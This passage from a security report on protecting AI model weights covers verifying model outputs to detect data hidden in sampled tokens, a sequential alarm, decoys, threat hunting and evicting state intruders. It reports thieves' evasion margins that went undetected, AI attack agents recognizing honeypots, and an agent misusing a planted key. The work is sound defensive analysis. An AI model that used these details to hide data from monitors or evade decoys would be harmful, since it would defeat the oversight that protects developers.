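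In the proposed system, the server that faces customers records each prompt, answer and seed. An isolated verification server picks answers at random and checks them with a trusted copy of the model. It can check a finished answer in a single pass, which uses the hardware about three to five times as efficiently as generating the answer. Random checks work well if a steady share of answers contains stolen data. If 1% of answers contain stolen data, 460 checks give a 99% chance of including at least one of them.

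Honest servers produce mismatches too. Computers round numbers, so the order in which a chip adds them can slightly change the result. When two tokens are almost tied, that small change can affect which one ranks first. Rinberg and colleagues ran one prompt 1,000 times with the same seed on OpenAI's 4o-mini, and at about 5% of the points in the text, the answers continued in more than one way. On a computer they controlled, with a different model, this happened at 0.2% of points.

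The verifier therefore has to accept a few tokens at some positions, and the number it accepts at each position limits how much data a thief can send there. The thief can send nothing where the verifier accepts only one token. Where it accepts two, the thief can send at most one bit by choosing between them. Adding up these limits over an answer gives the most data that any method could hide in it.

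Rinberg and colleagues measured this ceiling with 500 real chat prompts, answers of up to 500 tokens, and four open models of 3 to 30 billion weights. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check left less than 0.5% of the channel's capacity, which they describe as a more than 200-fold slowdown.

In the paper's main example, a one-terabyte model has "1000Gb" of traffic a day, and the check raises the theft time from about one day to more than 200. But Gb normally means gigabits, and 1,000 gigabits is 125 gigabytes, so the theft would take eight days without the check and about 1,600 with it. The paper's times are correct only if the traffic is 1,000 gigabytes a day. The paper also gives the false positive rate as below 1% in one place and as 0.01% in another. A service that produces a billion tokens a day would get up to ten million false flags a day at the first rate and 100,000 at the second.

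The slowdown also depends on how much of the channel the thief could use before the check. The 200-fold figure assumes a thief who could fill the whole channel with stolen data, but the server's answers would then be gibberish and customers would complain. A thief who must produce readable answers has much less room. If the usable share is a tenth, as Brown and colleagues assume, cutting it to 0.5% is a 20-fold slowdown. That is still a large gain, but the 289 days in the earlier table would then compare with 14 days, not 1.4.

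The guarantee rests on several conditions that an intruder would try to break:

- The verification server and its copy of the model are honest.
- Nobody can alter the logs or keep an answer out of them.
- The thief can't predict which answers the server will check.
- The thief can't choose the seeds.
- Every outgoing answer matches an incoming request, and no other way out exists.

Each condition adds a system to protect. The verification server also holds the weights, so an intruder could steal them from there too. But it only has to report whether an answer passed, so its egress cap can be extremely low.

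The tests covered text but not images, voice or speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a model by having a smaller one draft its answers. Speculative decoding may give a thief more room to hide data. The check also can't stop a customer from training a rival model on genuine answers, because those pass it. Rinberg and colleagues say the system can't protect weights by itself.

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* applies the same principle to international agreements on AI. It proposes passing all of a data center's traffic through a recording device, then challenging the operator to show that randomly chosen outputs came from a permitted computation. The two sides don't have to trust each other's hardware. The better the permitted computation predicts the output, the less undeclared information the output can carry.

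### Adding up weak evidence

Rinberg and colleagues score individual tokens but leave open how to combine the scores into an alarm. This is a serious gap because a patient thief leaves little evidence in any one token, and an alarm triggered by a single odd token will keep going off on honest traffic. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) propose an alarm that accumulates evidence across answers. Warr, who works at Anthropic, also co-wrote the paper by Rinberg and colleagues.

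Depending on the model, 41% to 87% of honest answers had at least one mismatch, so counting answers with a mismatch would not work. An honest mismatch usually happens when two tokens were nearly tied, so a mismatch is more suspicious when one token was far ahead. The new alarm therefore uses seven thresholds for how far ahead the expected token was, and records which of them a mismatch has passed in each answer.

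The next step resembles a series of bets. The monitor starts with a score of 1 for each threshold. After each answer it multiplies the score by

1 + λ(A − q),

where A is 1 if the answer passed the threshold and 0 if it didn't, q is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers pass it, and λ is the size of the bet. The monitor sets λ from earlier answers only, so the current answer can't influence it.

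Suppose honest answers pass a threshold 10% of the time and λ is 2. Each answer that passes multiplies the score by 2.8, and each one that fails multiplies it by 0.8. On honest traffic the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so the score has no expected growth. If a thief raises the pass rate to 30%, the score typically grows by about 16% per answer and reaches 200 after roughly 35 answers.

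The alarm sounds when the average of the seven scores reaches 200. By a theorem about fair bets, the chance of ever multiplying the stake by 200 is at most 1 in 200, however long the betting goes on. The researchers allow another 0.5% for errors in their estimates of the honest rates. The total risk of a false alarm is then at most 1% over the life of the monitor, whereas a daily test with a 1% error rate would produce three or four false alarms a year.

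They tested the alarm on four open models with 3 to 32 billion weights. For each model, they used 125 honest answers to set the thresholds and another 125 to estimate the honest rates. They then built 1,000 streams of 250 answers by resampling a recorded set. No honest stream set off the alarm, while a thief with limited knowledge of how the server picks its tokens set it off in every stream, after a median of 6 to 14 answers.

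A better-informed thief, who sent less data to stay close to the honest error rate, was much harder to catch. The table shows how many of this thief's streams the alarm caught at the fastest and slowest rates tested.

| Model | Slowest leak (bits per token) | Streams caught | Fastest leak (bits per token) | Streams caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.007 | 0% | 0.036 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.010 | 6% | 0.047 | 100% |
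| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.010 | 0% | 0.046 | 2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.007 | 0% | 0.030 | 0% |

The last two models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only some of their parts. They produced three to four times as many honest mismatches as the other two, which made the thief harder to detect. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues suspect that the design amplifies rounding differences, but they caution that four models are too few to tell. The alarm may work poorly for a developer that uses this design or runs its models on hardware with more numerical noise.

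They also compared their alarm with a version of the earlier method that sounds at the first token it classes as dangerous. That version never caught the less informed thief and went off on nearly every honest stream. The comparison is a little unfair, since Rinberg and colleagues never proposed reacting to a single token, but it shows why a per-token error rate is a poor guide to how an alarm will perform over months.

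The 1% limit on false alarms holds only while the traffic resembles the answers used to set up the monitor. A new model, a software update or a change in what customers ask may require new measurements. The thief can also choose some of the prompts. The monitor counts only answers that the verification server has checked, so if the server checks one in a hundred, the less informed thief could send 600 to 1,400 answers before a typical alarm.

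Rinberg and colleagues suggest responding to an alarm by limiting the accounts involved, isolating the server that produced the answers, and searching it for altered software. A developer can also hold each answer until it passes the check and regenerate it if it fails. This would stop a leak before the data got out, but every customer would wait a little longer.

Stealing a whole model through leaks that don't trigger the alarm would still be slow. A two-terabyte model compressed sixteenfold contains a trillion bits. At 0.03 bits per token, the highest rate that went completely undetected on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a thief would need about 33 trillion tokens. With 200,000 accounts that each receive ten pages a day, that would take more than 60 years.

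Small secrets could still leak. The honest answers from that model averaged about 280 tokens, so 250 answers at the same rate could carry around 2,100 bits, enough for eight encryption keys. If one of those keys opens a backup that the thief has already copied, neither the cap nor the alarm protects the weights.

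## Using decoys to expose an intruder

A decoy is a fake machine, account or file that nobody needs for work, so any contact with it is suspicious. Decoys can expose an intruder who is still searching for something to steal, whereas monitoring outbound traffic catches the intruder only after they have found something to send.

CISA published its first guidance on decoys in September 2026. In *CISA promotes a fresh way to deter cyberattackers* (Starks, 2026), an agency official said that decoys are a cheap way to detect an adversary who already has access and that they suit organizations that assume a breach. Intruders like Volt Typhoon are hard to detect with ordinary monitoring because they use valid logins and the victim's own tools.

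| Decoy | What staff plant | What triggers the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Machine, or honeypot | A server that answers like a real one but does no work | Any connection to it |
| Credential | An account, password or key that opens nothing valuable | Any attempt to use it |
| File | A document or database record that looks valuable | Someone reading or copying it |

Planted credentials and files are called honeytokens. Staff can also mark a file, for example with a unique string that monitoring software looks for in outgoing traffic, or with a link that contacts the company's server when someone opens the file. A thief can hide the string by encrypting the file before sending it out, and can keep the link from working by opening the file offline.

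### Why one alert can be enough

If a monitoring system checks ten million events a day and wrongly flags 0.1% of them, it produces 10,000 false alarms a day. Spending ten minutes on each would take more than 200 people working full time. If an intruder caused ten events in a day and the system flagged all of them, only about one alert in 1,000 would be real.

FDD (2021), a Washington research institute, gives the example of a real employee, Smith, and a decoy account for an invented one, Jones. Unusual activity on Smith's account may or may not mean a breach, but because Jones doesn't exist, any activity on the Jones account "indicates a breach."

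Vulnerability scanners, backup software and mistyped addresses can also touch a decoy. If such accidents cause one alert a week and intruders break in once every two years, staff will see about 104 false alerts per intrusion. Staff can investigate one alert a week properly, whereas the monitoring system would produce 7.3 million false alarms over the same two years.

### Where to put decoys

If a network has 200 real machines and 20 decoys, and an intruder contacts ten of them at random, the chance that all ten are real is

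200/220 × 199/219 × … × 191/211,

or about 38%. The intruder therefore touches at least one decoy about 62% of the time.

A patient intruder learns about the network before choosing targets. Volt Typhoon studied its victims for years, and the BRICKSTORM intruders read the mail of system administrators. Network diagrams and staff emails refer to the machines that people use, which are usually real rather than decoys. The table shows how the odds change if the intruder picks some of the ten targets from such documents and the rest at random.

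| Targets taken from the victim's documents | Chance of touching a decoy |
|---|---|
| None | 62% |
| Five | 39% |
| Eight | 18% |
| All ten | 0% |

Doubling the number of decoys to 40 raises the 18% only to 32% and leaves the 0% unchanged. Adding a few decoys to the documents works much better. If an intruder picks ten targets from a list of 40 machines and four of them are fake, the chance of touching a decoy is about 70%. The drawback is that employees who use the list may touch the decoys too.

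Decoys can also go where an intruder is almost certain to look, such as a domain controller's password database. Staff could add a fake administrator account with a weak password, and a login to that account would suggest that someone had copied the database and cracked the password. But an intruder who has the record of successful logins, as Volt Typhoon did, could notice that this administrator never logs in. So staff would have to schedule regular logins from one known machine and set an alert for logins from any other.

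### Experiments with professional attackers

The main experiments began with a three-person red team, which attacked a live research network four times, about six months apart. *Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, 2022) describes what happened as the team learned more. At first the testers didn't know about the decoys, which made up 19% of the machines on that part of the network but drew 83% of the team's exploits. When these exploits failed, the testers blamed their typing or their tools.

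Before the second attack, the researchers told the testers that there were decoys, which made them more cautious but no better at spotting the fakes. For the third, the researchers said there were decoys but removed them all, and the testers confidently labeled real machines as fake. Before the fourth, the researchers gave the testers the decoy system's user guide. The testers then avoided detection, but only by using slower, older methods and sending no packets on the network.

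*The Tularosa study*, by Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues, tested the same idea on more than 130 professional red-teamers, each working alone on an identical copy of a simulated network. It was the largest study of its kind on professionals that the researchers knew of. Every network had 50 real machines, and half of the groups also faced 50 decoys. The decoys responded to scans much as real machines would, but every exploit against them failed. Half of the groups read a warning that there might be deception on the network.

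*Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analyzed the first day's results for 123 of the participants.

| Group | People | Average number of successful exploits they reported | Average minutes until first decoy alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys, no warning | 35 | 8.4 | – |
| No decoys, warning | 28 | 4.8 | – |
| Decoys, no warning | 30 | 2.3 | 21 |
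| Decoys, warning | 30 | 1.9 | 12 |

Everyone who faced decoys set off an alert before reporting a successful exploit of a real machine. Only one person correctly identified any decoys, and that person also mistook several real machines for decoys. The warning without decoys had no statistically significant effect.

The perfect detection rate is partly due to the experiment's design. With equal numbers of real and fake machines, even an intruder who contacted ten machines at random would touch a decoy more than 99.9% of the time, and most participants began by scanning widely. A company with ten real machines for every decoy should expect a lower rate. In an earlier experiment with web decoys, which *Evaluating Deception and Moving Target Defense with Network Attack Simulation* (2023) summarizes, the decoys detected 67% of 150 participants.

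The result closest to measuring theft is less clear than the others. The researchers found evidence that 13 participants who faced no decoys and six who did had taken valuable files. They call this reduction significant in their discussion, but their test fell just short of the usual threshold (p = 0.055). The six who took files despite the decoys had all set off alerts. However, an alert prevents a theft only if someone cuts off the intruder before the copying finishes, and the experiment had no live defenders to respond.

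*The Moonraker Study*, a follow-up by Shade, Rogers and colleagues, gave participants a specific file-theft task and placed the deception on the machines themselves. Significantly fewer participants completed the task when the deception was present, and those who did took longer. Ferguson-Walter, who leads the NSA's research on deception, worked on all three experiments, so they support one another less than experiments by three independent teams would.

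### What the experiments can't show about state teams

Red-teamers are probably the best available substitute for state intruders, since no state team will take part in a controlled trial. In the experiments, skilled people found it hard to tell a simple decoy from a real machine, and they blamed themselves when an attack failed.

But the participants had one day on each network and faced no consequences if caught. All were American professionals who had agreed to take part, and over 70% normally worked in teams. Ferguson-Walter acknowledges that the time limit probably made many of them less cautious. A state team can spend the first month reading documents. It can also collect logins without touching a decoy by recording traffic, as Salt Typhoon did on routers it controlled.

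The three-person team's fourth attack is therefore probably the best guide to how a state team would act. Decoys made the testers slower and quieter, but the testers also went undetected. The delay helps a model developer only if its staff find the intruder in the meantime.

A company can safely say that it uses decoys, but it should keep the list of them and their technical details off any network an intruder might be reading. In trials run by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), 90% of organizations preferred not to advertise their decoys, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance*. But in the Tularosa study, a vague warning did the defenders no harm. Participants who read it aimed at twice as many decoys as those who didn't, though only half as many tried to log in to one. The earlier team, by contrast, escaped with the help of the user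 guide.

### The British trials

According to UKAuthority's *NCSC collects evidence on cyber deception*, the NCSC wanted to know whether decoys find intruders who are already inside, whether they keep finding new ones, and whether attackers change their behavior when they know a country uses decoys widely. The trials involved 121 British organizations, 14 commercial suppliers and ten product tests.

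The findings, published in December 2025, include no numbers that answer the first two questions. Most participants thought that decoys could help, but ITPro's *The NCSC touts honeypots and ‘cyber deception’ tactics* reported a lack of measures based on outcomes. The trials are therefore useful evidence about how to run decoys, but only weak evidence about whether decoys catch spies. The NCSC still plans at least 5,000 decoys on the British internet, 20,000 inside internal networks, 200,000 in cloud systems and two million honeytokens. A deployment of that size could supply the missing numbers if the NCSC counts the intruders it finds.

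### Fake weight files

CISA's definition of honeytokens covers files, but no published trial appears to have tested fake model weights. A developer could put a two-terabyte file with a believable name on an old backup server and set an alert to go off whenever anyone reads it. The contents matter less than the name and location. An intruder could probably tell random numbers from real weights by reading a small sample, but that read would trigger the alert.

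Before opening the decoy file, the intruder can also check details such as who last used it and whether any job loads it. A dummy job that loads the file every day would make it look used, and staff would exempt that job from the alert. Backup and antivirus software may need exemptions too, and each exemption leaves an account that an intruder could use to read the file without triggering the alert.

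Cloning is a bigger problem. If intruders clone the server that holds the decoy file, as the BRICKSTORM group did with domain controllers, they can read the file on the clone without setting off the alert on the original server. Staff would need a second alert, based on the console's log, that goes off when anyone clones the server.

A planted credential for the key server, which releases the key to the encrypted weights, may be a better decoy than a fake file and takes up almost no space. An intruder can copy a file and study it elsewhere, but a credential is useless until someone presents it to the company's server, where staff can log the attempt. These decoys belong mainly on the ordinary network, where an intruder is likely to search first. Inside the enclave, they would add software to machines that should run as little of it as possible.

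Decoys are most useful together with an egress cap. A cap that makes an intruder take 23 days to send out a model gives staff time to investigate an alert. In the earlier case of 1,000 servers with separate caps, the theft takes 33 minutes, so the alert has to cut the connection automatically.

### How decoys go wrong

A decoy that doesn't fit its surroundings looks artificial, but one that copies the real systems too closely can reveal their design and naming conventions, according to TechRadar's *The evolution of cyber deception*. Decoys also need maintenance as the network changes, because a fake server running last year's software among updated machines will stand out. The NCSC found that badly configured decoys may miss intruders, give staff false confidence or let attackers in.

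Someone also needs to be responsible for decoy alerts, because even a reliable alert is useless in a separate system that nobody checks. Zeltser (2026), in *Is Cyber Deception a Must-Have This Time?*, blames the limited use of decoys largely on competition for defenders' attention, and has not seen major security frameworks, contracts or insurance policies require them.

Decoys can also mislead employees. A researcher who finds a fake model in the company's list might spend a day trying to run it. Telling everyone which entries are fake would prevent that, but an intruder who reads staff mail would find out too. A reasonable compromise is for two or three people to keep a list of the decoys offline and for security staff to ask them about every alert before accusing anyone.

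### AI as decoy builder and attacker

Defenders have long had to trade realism against risk in their decoys. A fake server that only answers scans is safe but shallow. A full working system is more convincing, but an intruder can take it over. Language models seemed to offer a way out because they can make up believable replies to an intruder's commands without a real system behind them. *SoK*, a survey of this work by Bridges, Muñoz and Henriksson (2025), treats self-improving decoys of this kind as a goal for future research.

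*A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system in which an AI model reads an application's source code and plans traps for it before the application goes live. Once a visitor springs the traps and the system confirms an attack, a router sends all of that visitor's later requests to an isolated copy. In tests, ARTEX, the AI agents used in the ConnectWise attack, compromised none of the real targets, and every confirmed success was on the copy. The system protects a web application from hostile visitors, but an intruder who uses a researcher's account and makes the requests that researchers normally make might never set off a trap.

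With the right instructions, AI attackers may easily recognize decoys. *Say Shibboleth* reports that one AI hacking tool correctly identified open-source honeypots 97% of the time when its prompt listed the telltale signs, and 19% of the time without them. A prepared attacker is therefore likely to spot a well-known free honeypot that a defender has installed unchanged. But AI agents don't always avoid the decoys they recognize. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* cites other research that found agents keep acting on traps they say they have recognized.

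Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, measured what decoys add to ordinary repairs. In a first test, an AI agent that could reach a real leaked key took it and exported the protected records in six requests, ignoring every decoy nearby. Ghifiardi then ran 60 sessions with a small model, 20 under each of three conditions:

| Condition | Sessions in which the agent stole the records | Sessions in which the system cut the agent off |
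|---|---|---|
| Real key still leaking | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Leak closed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Leak closed and a fake key in its place | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Closing the leak prevented all the thefts. The fake key prevented no additional thefts, but it identified the attacker, which matters if the attacker would otherwise look for another leak. The models were small and the target was a single mock application, so a stronger agent might have found another way in. In a separate test with a real honeypot program, the system blocked the attacker about 0.3 seconds after the attacker began logging in to the decoy, which is fast enough to matter against agents that can break in within hours.

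In another run, a legitimate AI agent had the correct key in its instructions but found the fake one, used it instead and lost its access. Few human employees would do that, but at a developer whose agents do much of the research, such mistakes could cause the false alarms that decoys are supposed to avoid. Ghifiardi recommends responses that staff can easily reverse, such as blocking one client for 15 minutes. This gives staff a little time to decide whether to start hunting for an intruder, without interrupting a legitimate agent for long.

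## Hunting for dormant intruders and removing them

An intruder who never touches a decoy sets off no alert, so staff have to go looking. *TTP-Based Hunting* (Daszczyszak, Ellis and colleagues, 2019), written at MITRE for the US military's Cyber Command, gives a procedure for this and compares three ways to search a network.

Hunters can look for known traces, such as the internet addresses or file fingerprints from earlier attacks, but intruders can easily change these. Hunters can also look for unusual activity, but ordinary work varies so much that this raises many false alarms. Daszczyszak and colleagues recommend searching for behavior that the victim's technology forces on an intruder. For example, there are a limited number of ways to steal passwords from a Windows network, and an intruder has to use one of them or put a lot of work into inventing another.

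Yoder and colleagues never saw the group behind the BRICKSTORM malware use the same sample or control address twice, so a list of traces from one victim was of little use to the next.

### One hunt from start to finish

The cloning of domain controllers, which the BRICKSTORM intruders did in at least two cases, makes a good example.

1. **Form a hypothesis.** An intruder has cloned a server that holds passwords and read the files from the copy. The hypothesis should describe the behavior and leave out the particular tool, because the intruder may use a different tool next time.
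2. **Choose the records.** The console that manages the virtual machines logs every clone. Staff check that the log covers the whole period and has no gaps, for instance by counting its entries per day.
3. **Search.** Hunters list each clone of a domain controller, password vault or sign-on server. They look first at clones that someone deleted soon afterward and at those made between 01:00 and 10:00 UTC, when this group mostly worked. Those hours are the working day in Beijing and the evening and night in New York.
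4. **Confirm.** Backup software also makes clones, so hunters ask the administrators whether they intended each one. If nobody did, the hunters trace what the same account did before and after.
5. **Keep the search running.** Staff turn the search into a permanent alarm for any unplanned clone of those servers.

The last step, automating the search, saves the most work. Once hunters have tuned a search to return only a few false hits, they can have a computer run it and move on to another hypothesis.

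An intruder may have tampered with some of the logs, but probably not all of them. Daszczyszak and colleagues suggest looking for connections that one machine recorded and the other did not. If a file server logged a connection from a laptop and the laptop's log has no matching entry, someone may have disabled the laptop's monitoring.

### Where a quiet intruder leaves traces

Antivirus software has nothing to recognize when an intruder uses valid accounts and built-in tools. Much of the other evidence, such as which programs were running and what they did, disappears unless a sensor records it at the time. A dormant intruder also does very little. At one victim, Volt Typhoon probably copied the password database from three domain controllers over four years. If an intruder makes three widely spaced copies in four years, a 90-day log has about an 18% chance (3 × 90/1,461) of containing one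 of them.

Hunters therefore focus on places where legitimate activity is rare or predictable. The table draws on the searches that Yoder and colleagues recommend for BRICKSTORM.

| Place | What hunters look for | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Firewalls and other network devices | Contact with any internet address that doesn't belong to the manufacturer | Firewall and address-lookup logs |
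| Windows machines | Logins that come from a network device | Login logs and the User Access Log, a separate record on Windows servers |
| Virtualization hosts | Clones, short-lived accounts, remote logins and virtual machines nobody ordered | The console's event and audit logs |
| Service accounts | A program's account browsing through folders, especially those with saved passwords | Windows' record of the folders each user has opened |
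| Cloud mail | An application reading key people's mail from unfamiliar addresses | The mail service's audit log |
| Backups | Malware that the intruder has since deleted | The backup files |

The hunt starts with network devices because they should almost never log in to a Windows desktop or contact an unfamiliar internet address. A few exceptions are legitimate, such as a remote-access gateway that queries a domain controller to verify a user's identity, but the gateway should always use the same account.

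Before any of these searches, staff need a list of every device, including those that can't run security software. They can find forgotten devices by scanning the network for live addresses and comparing them with the addresses that the security software covers.

Some traces exist only in a record of changes. A log that Yoder and colleagues published shows that the intruders created an administrator's account on the console, used it to install BRICKSTORM and then deleted the account, all in under 13 minutes. A hunter who reviewed the list of current accounts the next day would not have found it.

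Rare logins can also expose a stolen user account. Yoder and colleagues suggest checking a year of mail records, if the company has them, for the people whose mail a spy would most want to read. They would look for a single session that moved among several internet addresses far from where the person normally works.

### How far back the records go

Intruders in the BRICKSTORM cases stayed for an average of 393 days. If a company keeps logs for 90 days and discovers an intruder on day 393, its logs begin around day 303, so they can't show how the intruder got in or anything that happened in the first ten months, which is 77% of the stay.

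If the daily chance of discovery is constant, as in the earlier estimate of how long a theft can go unnoticed, stays follow an exponential curve. The chance that the logs still reach back to the entry is then

1 − exp(−retention/393).

| Logs kept for | Chance that they include the entry |
|---|---|
| 30 days | 7% |
| 90 days | 20% |
| One year | 60% |
| Two years | 84% |
| Three years | 94% |

*Technical Approaches to Uncovering and Remediating Malicious Activity* (Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, 2020), joint guidance from cybersecurity agencies in five countries, advises keeping logs for at least a year. Given an average intruder stay of 393 days, a company with a long-lived secret has good reason to keep them for three years.

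Storing logs is less of an obstacle than it used to be. Daszczyszak and colleagues cite research in which 100 to 200 megabytes of Windows audit data per machine per day was enough to detect 85% of the malware that ran. At 200 megabytes, 1,000 machines produce 73 terabytes a year, a modest amount for a company that trains AI models. The logs also have to be kept where the intruder can't edit them, and CISA recommends a central store separate from the network it records.

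Hunters can sometimes find evidence from before the main logs begin. The User Access Log often covers a much longer period than ordinary Windows logs, and old backups preserve files that intruders later removed. In several cases, Mandiant had to examine a machine's backups to learn that BRICKSTORM had been on it.

### What a clean hunt is worth

Suppose a company thinks there is a 20% chance that a state intruder is inside, and its hunters would find 60% of the intruders who are present. Among 1,000 such companies, 200 have an intruder. The hunts find 120 and miss 80, while the other 800 companies correctly get a clean result. Of the 880 clean results, 80 are wrong, so the chance that an intruder remains is

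80/880, or about 9%.

A second, equally good and fully independent hunt would find 48 of the remaining 80, reducing the chance to 32/832, or 3.8%.

Hunters who search the same records again can't expect that, because the records contain no trace of some intruders. If 60 of the 200 left no trace, the first hunt found 120 of the 140 who were visible. An equally good second search finds about 17 of the other 20, which leaves 63 of 863 clean results wrong. The chance that a clean result is wrong has fallen only from 9% to 7.3%.

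AI agents can read far more log entries than people can, which should help find the intruders that appear in the records. In this example, though, even a search that caught all of those intruders would leave 60 of 860, or 7%. The company would gain more by using the same effort to search records it hasn't yet examined, such as backups or the disks of its network devices.

Both inputs are guesses. The 20% should rise if similar companies have found intruders, and the 60% should fall if important logs are missing.

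### What hunts have found

In July 2025, CISA (2025) and the US Coast Guard published the results of a hunt at an American critical infrastructure organization that had invited them in. They found no sign of an intruder, but they couldn't search for every behavior in their plan, partly because the organization's logs were inadequate. It didn't send workstation logs to its central system or record typed commands in detail, and its logs didn't go back far enough. CISA wrote that these gaps prevented a search for living-off-the-land techniques and misuse of valid accounts, the methods Volt Typhoon relied on. If such a hunt would find only 30% of intruders, a clean result would lower a 20% estimated chance of an intruder to about 15%.

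The hunt still found weaknesses that a state intruder could exploit. Many workstations shared the same administrator accounts, whose passwords were in readable scripts. The team used one of those accounts to connect from one workstation to another. The team could also reach the part of the network that held the industrial control systems from an ordinary user's workstation.

Cyber Command hunts for intruders on other countries' networks at their invitation. It carried out 28 of these operations from 2018 to May 2022 and had reached 55 by late 2023, on more than 75 networks in 27 countries, according to SecurityWeek. In April 2026 the command's leader, Rudd, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that its personnel had deployed more than 100 times to over 30 countries, including more than two dozen missions in 2025. The command has released more than 90 malware samples from this work, which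 other defenders can use. The published figures don't include how many hunts found a state intruder, so they don't give a success rate.

John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, expected many organizations that hunted for the group using BRICKSTORM to find that it had been in their networks for some time, according to The Stack's *SaaS firms urged to threat hunt for BRICKSTORM*. Searching for patterns in the program's code proved the most effective way to find it on network devices, but that may not last. Google Cloud found that in September 2025, the month Google published those patterns, intruders at some victims replaced BRICKSTORM with a new backdoor, GRIMBOLT. The timing may be a coincidence, but a hunter who searched those machines in October for BRICKSTORM alone would probably have declared them clean.

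Hunters outside a victim's network can sometimes reveal intrusions that the victim's own logs might never show. Lumen's researchers followed Volt Typhoon through the hacked routers that carried its traffic, and DiMolfetta reported that they traced three years of activity against government, defense and infrastructure networks.

Occasional hunts are less useful against the AI agents that attackers used in 2026, because the agents can change their malware between hunts and, as in the ConnectWise campaign, gain privileged access within hours. A monthly hunt may still find what such an attacker leaves behind, but only permanent alarms built from earlier hunts are fast enough to interrupt the attack.

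### Watching or acting

Once hunters confirm an intruder, the five agencies advise collecting evidence before blocking it. If staff block one control address, the intruder switches to another and the defenders lose sight of its traffic. If they reset one password, the intruder uses a different one or forges a login. Even visiting the intruder's server can reveal that someone has noticed. Staff should also discuss the investigation on phones and accounts outside the affected network, since the intruder may be reading their mail.

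The BRICKSTORM intruders typically had one active backdoor and at least two in reserve. If investigators have an 80% chance of finding each of three backdoors, their chance of finding all three is 0.8³, or 51%. If two more weeks of quiet work raise the chance for each backdoor to 95%, the chance of finding all three rises to 86%. Acting before then would therefore leave the intruder with a way back about half the time, and the intruder would know that the defenders are looking.

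When the target is a secret file, waiting can be more dangerous than alerting the intruder. Even with outbound traffic capped at one megabyte per second, an intruder could compress a two-terabyte model sixteenfold and remove it in 1.4 days, so two weeks of observation would be far too long. If the intruder may be able to reach the weights, staff should first cut the enclave's outbound connection, even though the intruder may notice, and then investigate the rest of the network. Watching makes more sense if the intruder is on an office network with no route to the weights.

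As a middle course, the five agencies suggest quietly reducing the rights of the affected accounts when staff don't want to alert the intruder. A company could remove an account's access to the weights during a routine review of everyone's permissions, which would look less like a response to a discovery.

### Closing every way back

After the SolarWinds campaign, CISA wrote the most detailed public instructions for removing a state intruder, CISA's *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise*. It tells agencies to carry out the steps completely and in order. The main ones are:

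1. Disconnect the network from the internet.
2. Reset the account that protects Windows login tickets, twice.
3. Remove known malware, and reload the software of network devices.
4. Cancel any second-factor device that nobody can account for.
5. Rebuild the machines that the intruder altered.
6. Replace passwords and keys, including those of programs and network devices.
7. Separate the cloud accounts from the company's own network and clean them up.
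8. Restart every server and workstation, and check that staff have finished each step.

Staff take the network offline first so that the intruder can't respond during the remaining steps. Otherwise, an intruder with one working account could create new accounts as fast as staff closed the old ones.

The second step is to stop the intruder from forging logins. A domain controller gives each user a ticket that proves who they are, and protects it with a key made from the password of an account called krbtgt. An intruder who has copied the password database has that key and can write a ticket for anyone, so resetting users' passwords doesn't help. Staff have to reset the krbtgt password twice, because Windows also keeps the previous password and the stolen key still works after one reset. They have to wait for the first reset to reach every domain controller before starting the second, and the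 wait can be long in a large network.

Computers have their own passwords, which Windows changes every 30 days by default. CISA advises shortening the interval to two or three days during the eviction so that stolen passwords stop working sooner.

Defenders also need to remove intruders' access through cloud identities. CISA's list of countermeasures includes replacing the certificate that signs login tokens, removing an intruder's credentials from applications and canceling refresh tokens. Changing employees' passwords alone could have left the SolarWinds and Midnight Blizzard intruders with access through the cloud.

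Few organizations remove intruders often enough to be good at it. Jermaine Roebuck, who heads threat hunting at CISA, said that over the years the agency had seen organizations struggle to choose the right steps and put them in the right order. CISA's *Eviction Strategies Tool Released* (2025) announced a free tool, built by MITRE, that matches an intruder's known behavior with more than 100 countermeasures and produces a plan. The plan can only be as complete as the investigation behind it, because the tool can't match behavior that nobody found.

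CISA's *SolarWinds and AD M365 Compromise Risk Decisions for Leaders* warns that the network will have to stay offline for several days during an eviction. An AI developer that sells access to a model would lose service for that time, which gives managers a reason to delay the eviction or do only part of it. Eviction is easier if the enclave has a separate identity system, because staff can reset and rebuild the enclave first, without shutting down the whole company.

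### Rebuilding from trusted sources

Deleting the malware that investigators found leaves in place any they missed. BlackBerry's *13 Deadly Sins of APT Incident Response Part 3* (2022) recommends rebuilding systems from the ground up and lists manual removal of backdoors among the serious mistakes. Restoring a backup is safe only if the company is very confident about when the intrusion began and what the intruder did. A company with 90 days of logs can't be that confident about an intruder who stayed for more than a year, and it might restore a backup that already contains the backdoor.

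CISA's rule for choosing which machines to rebuild is less drastic. Staff should rebuild a machine if the intruder altered it, but they may be able to leave it alone if the intruder only read its data. They should also treat every password found on a compromised machine as stolen, and every system that someone later logged in to with those accounts as compromised. This works like the reachability graph, but it follows actual logins instead of the connections the network allows. When the logs don't go back far enough to rule a machine out, rebuilding it is safer. A developer should probably rebuild every machine near the weights.

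Installing a fresh operating system doesn't clean the firmware underneath it. CISA advises comparing the software on network devices with the vendor's known good version and, if possible, reloading that version and restarting. Staff also need to compare the settings a device is using with those it will load at restart, because an intruder may have changed only the second set.

A compromised device may report the correct firmware fingerprint while running something else, or appear to accept new firmware without installing it. If staff can't check the firmware from outside the device, the surest remedy is to replace the hardware, which is affordable for a firewall but expensive for a rack of AI accelerators. An intruder in a server's baseboard controller can also survive a reinstallation of the operating system, so these controllers add to the work.

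Hunters should repeat their searches for at least a year after an eviction and include any access routes they discovered during the cleanup. A quiet month doesn't prove that the eviction worked, since one copy of BRICKSTORM had a timer set for a date months ahead.

### Salt Typhoon's slow removal

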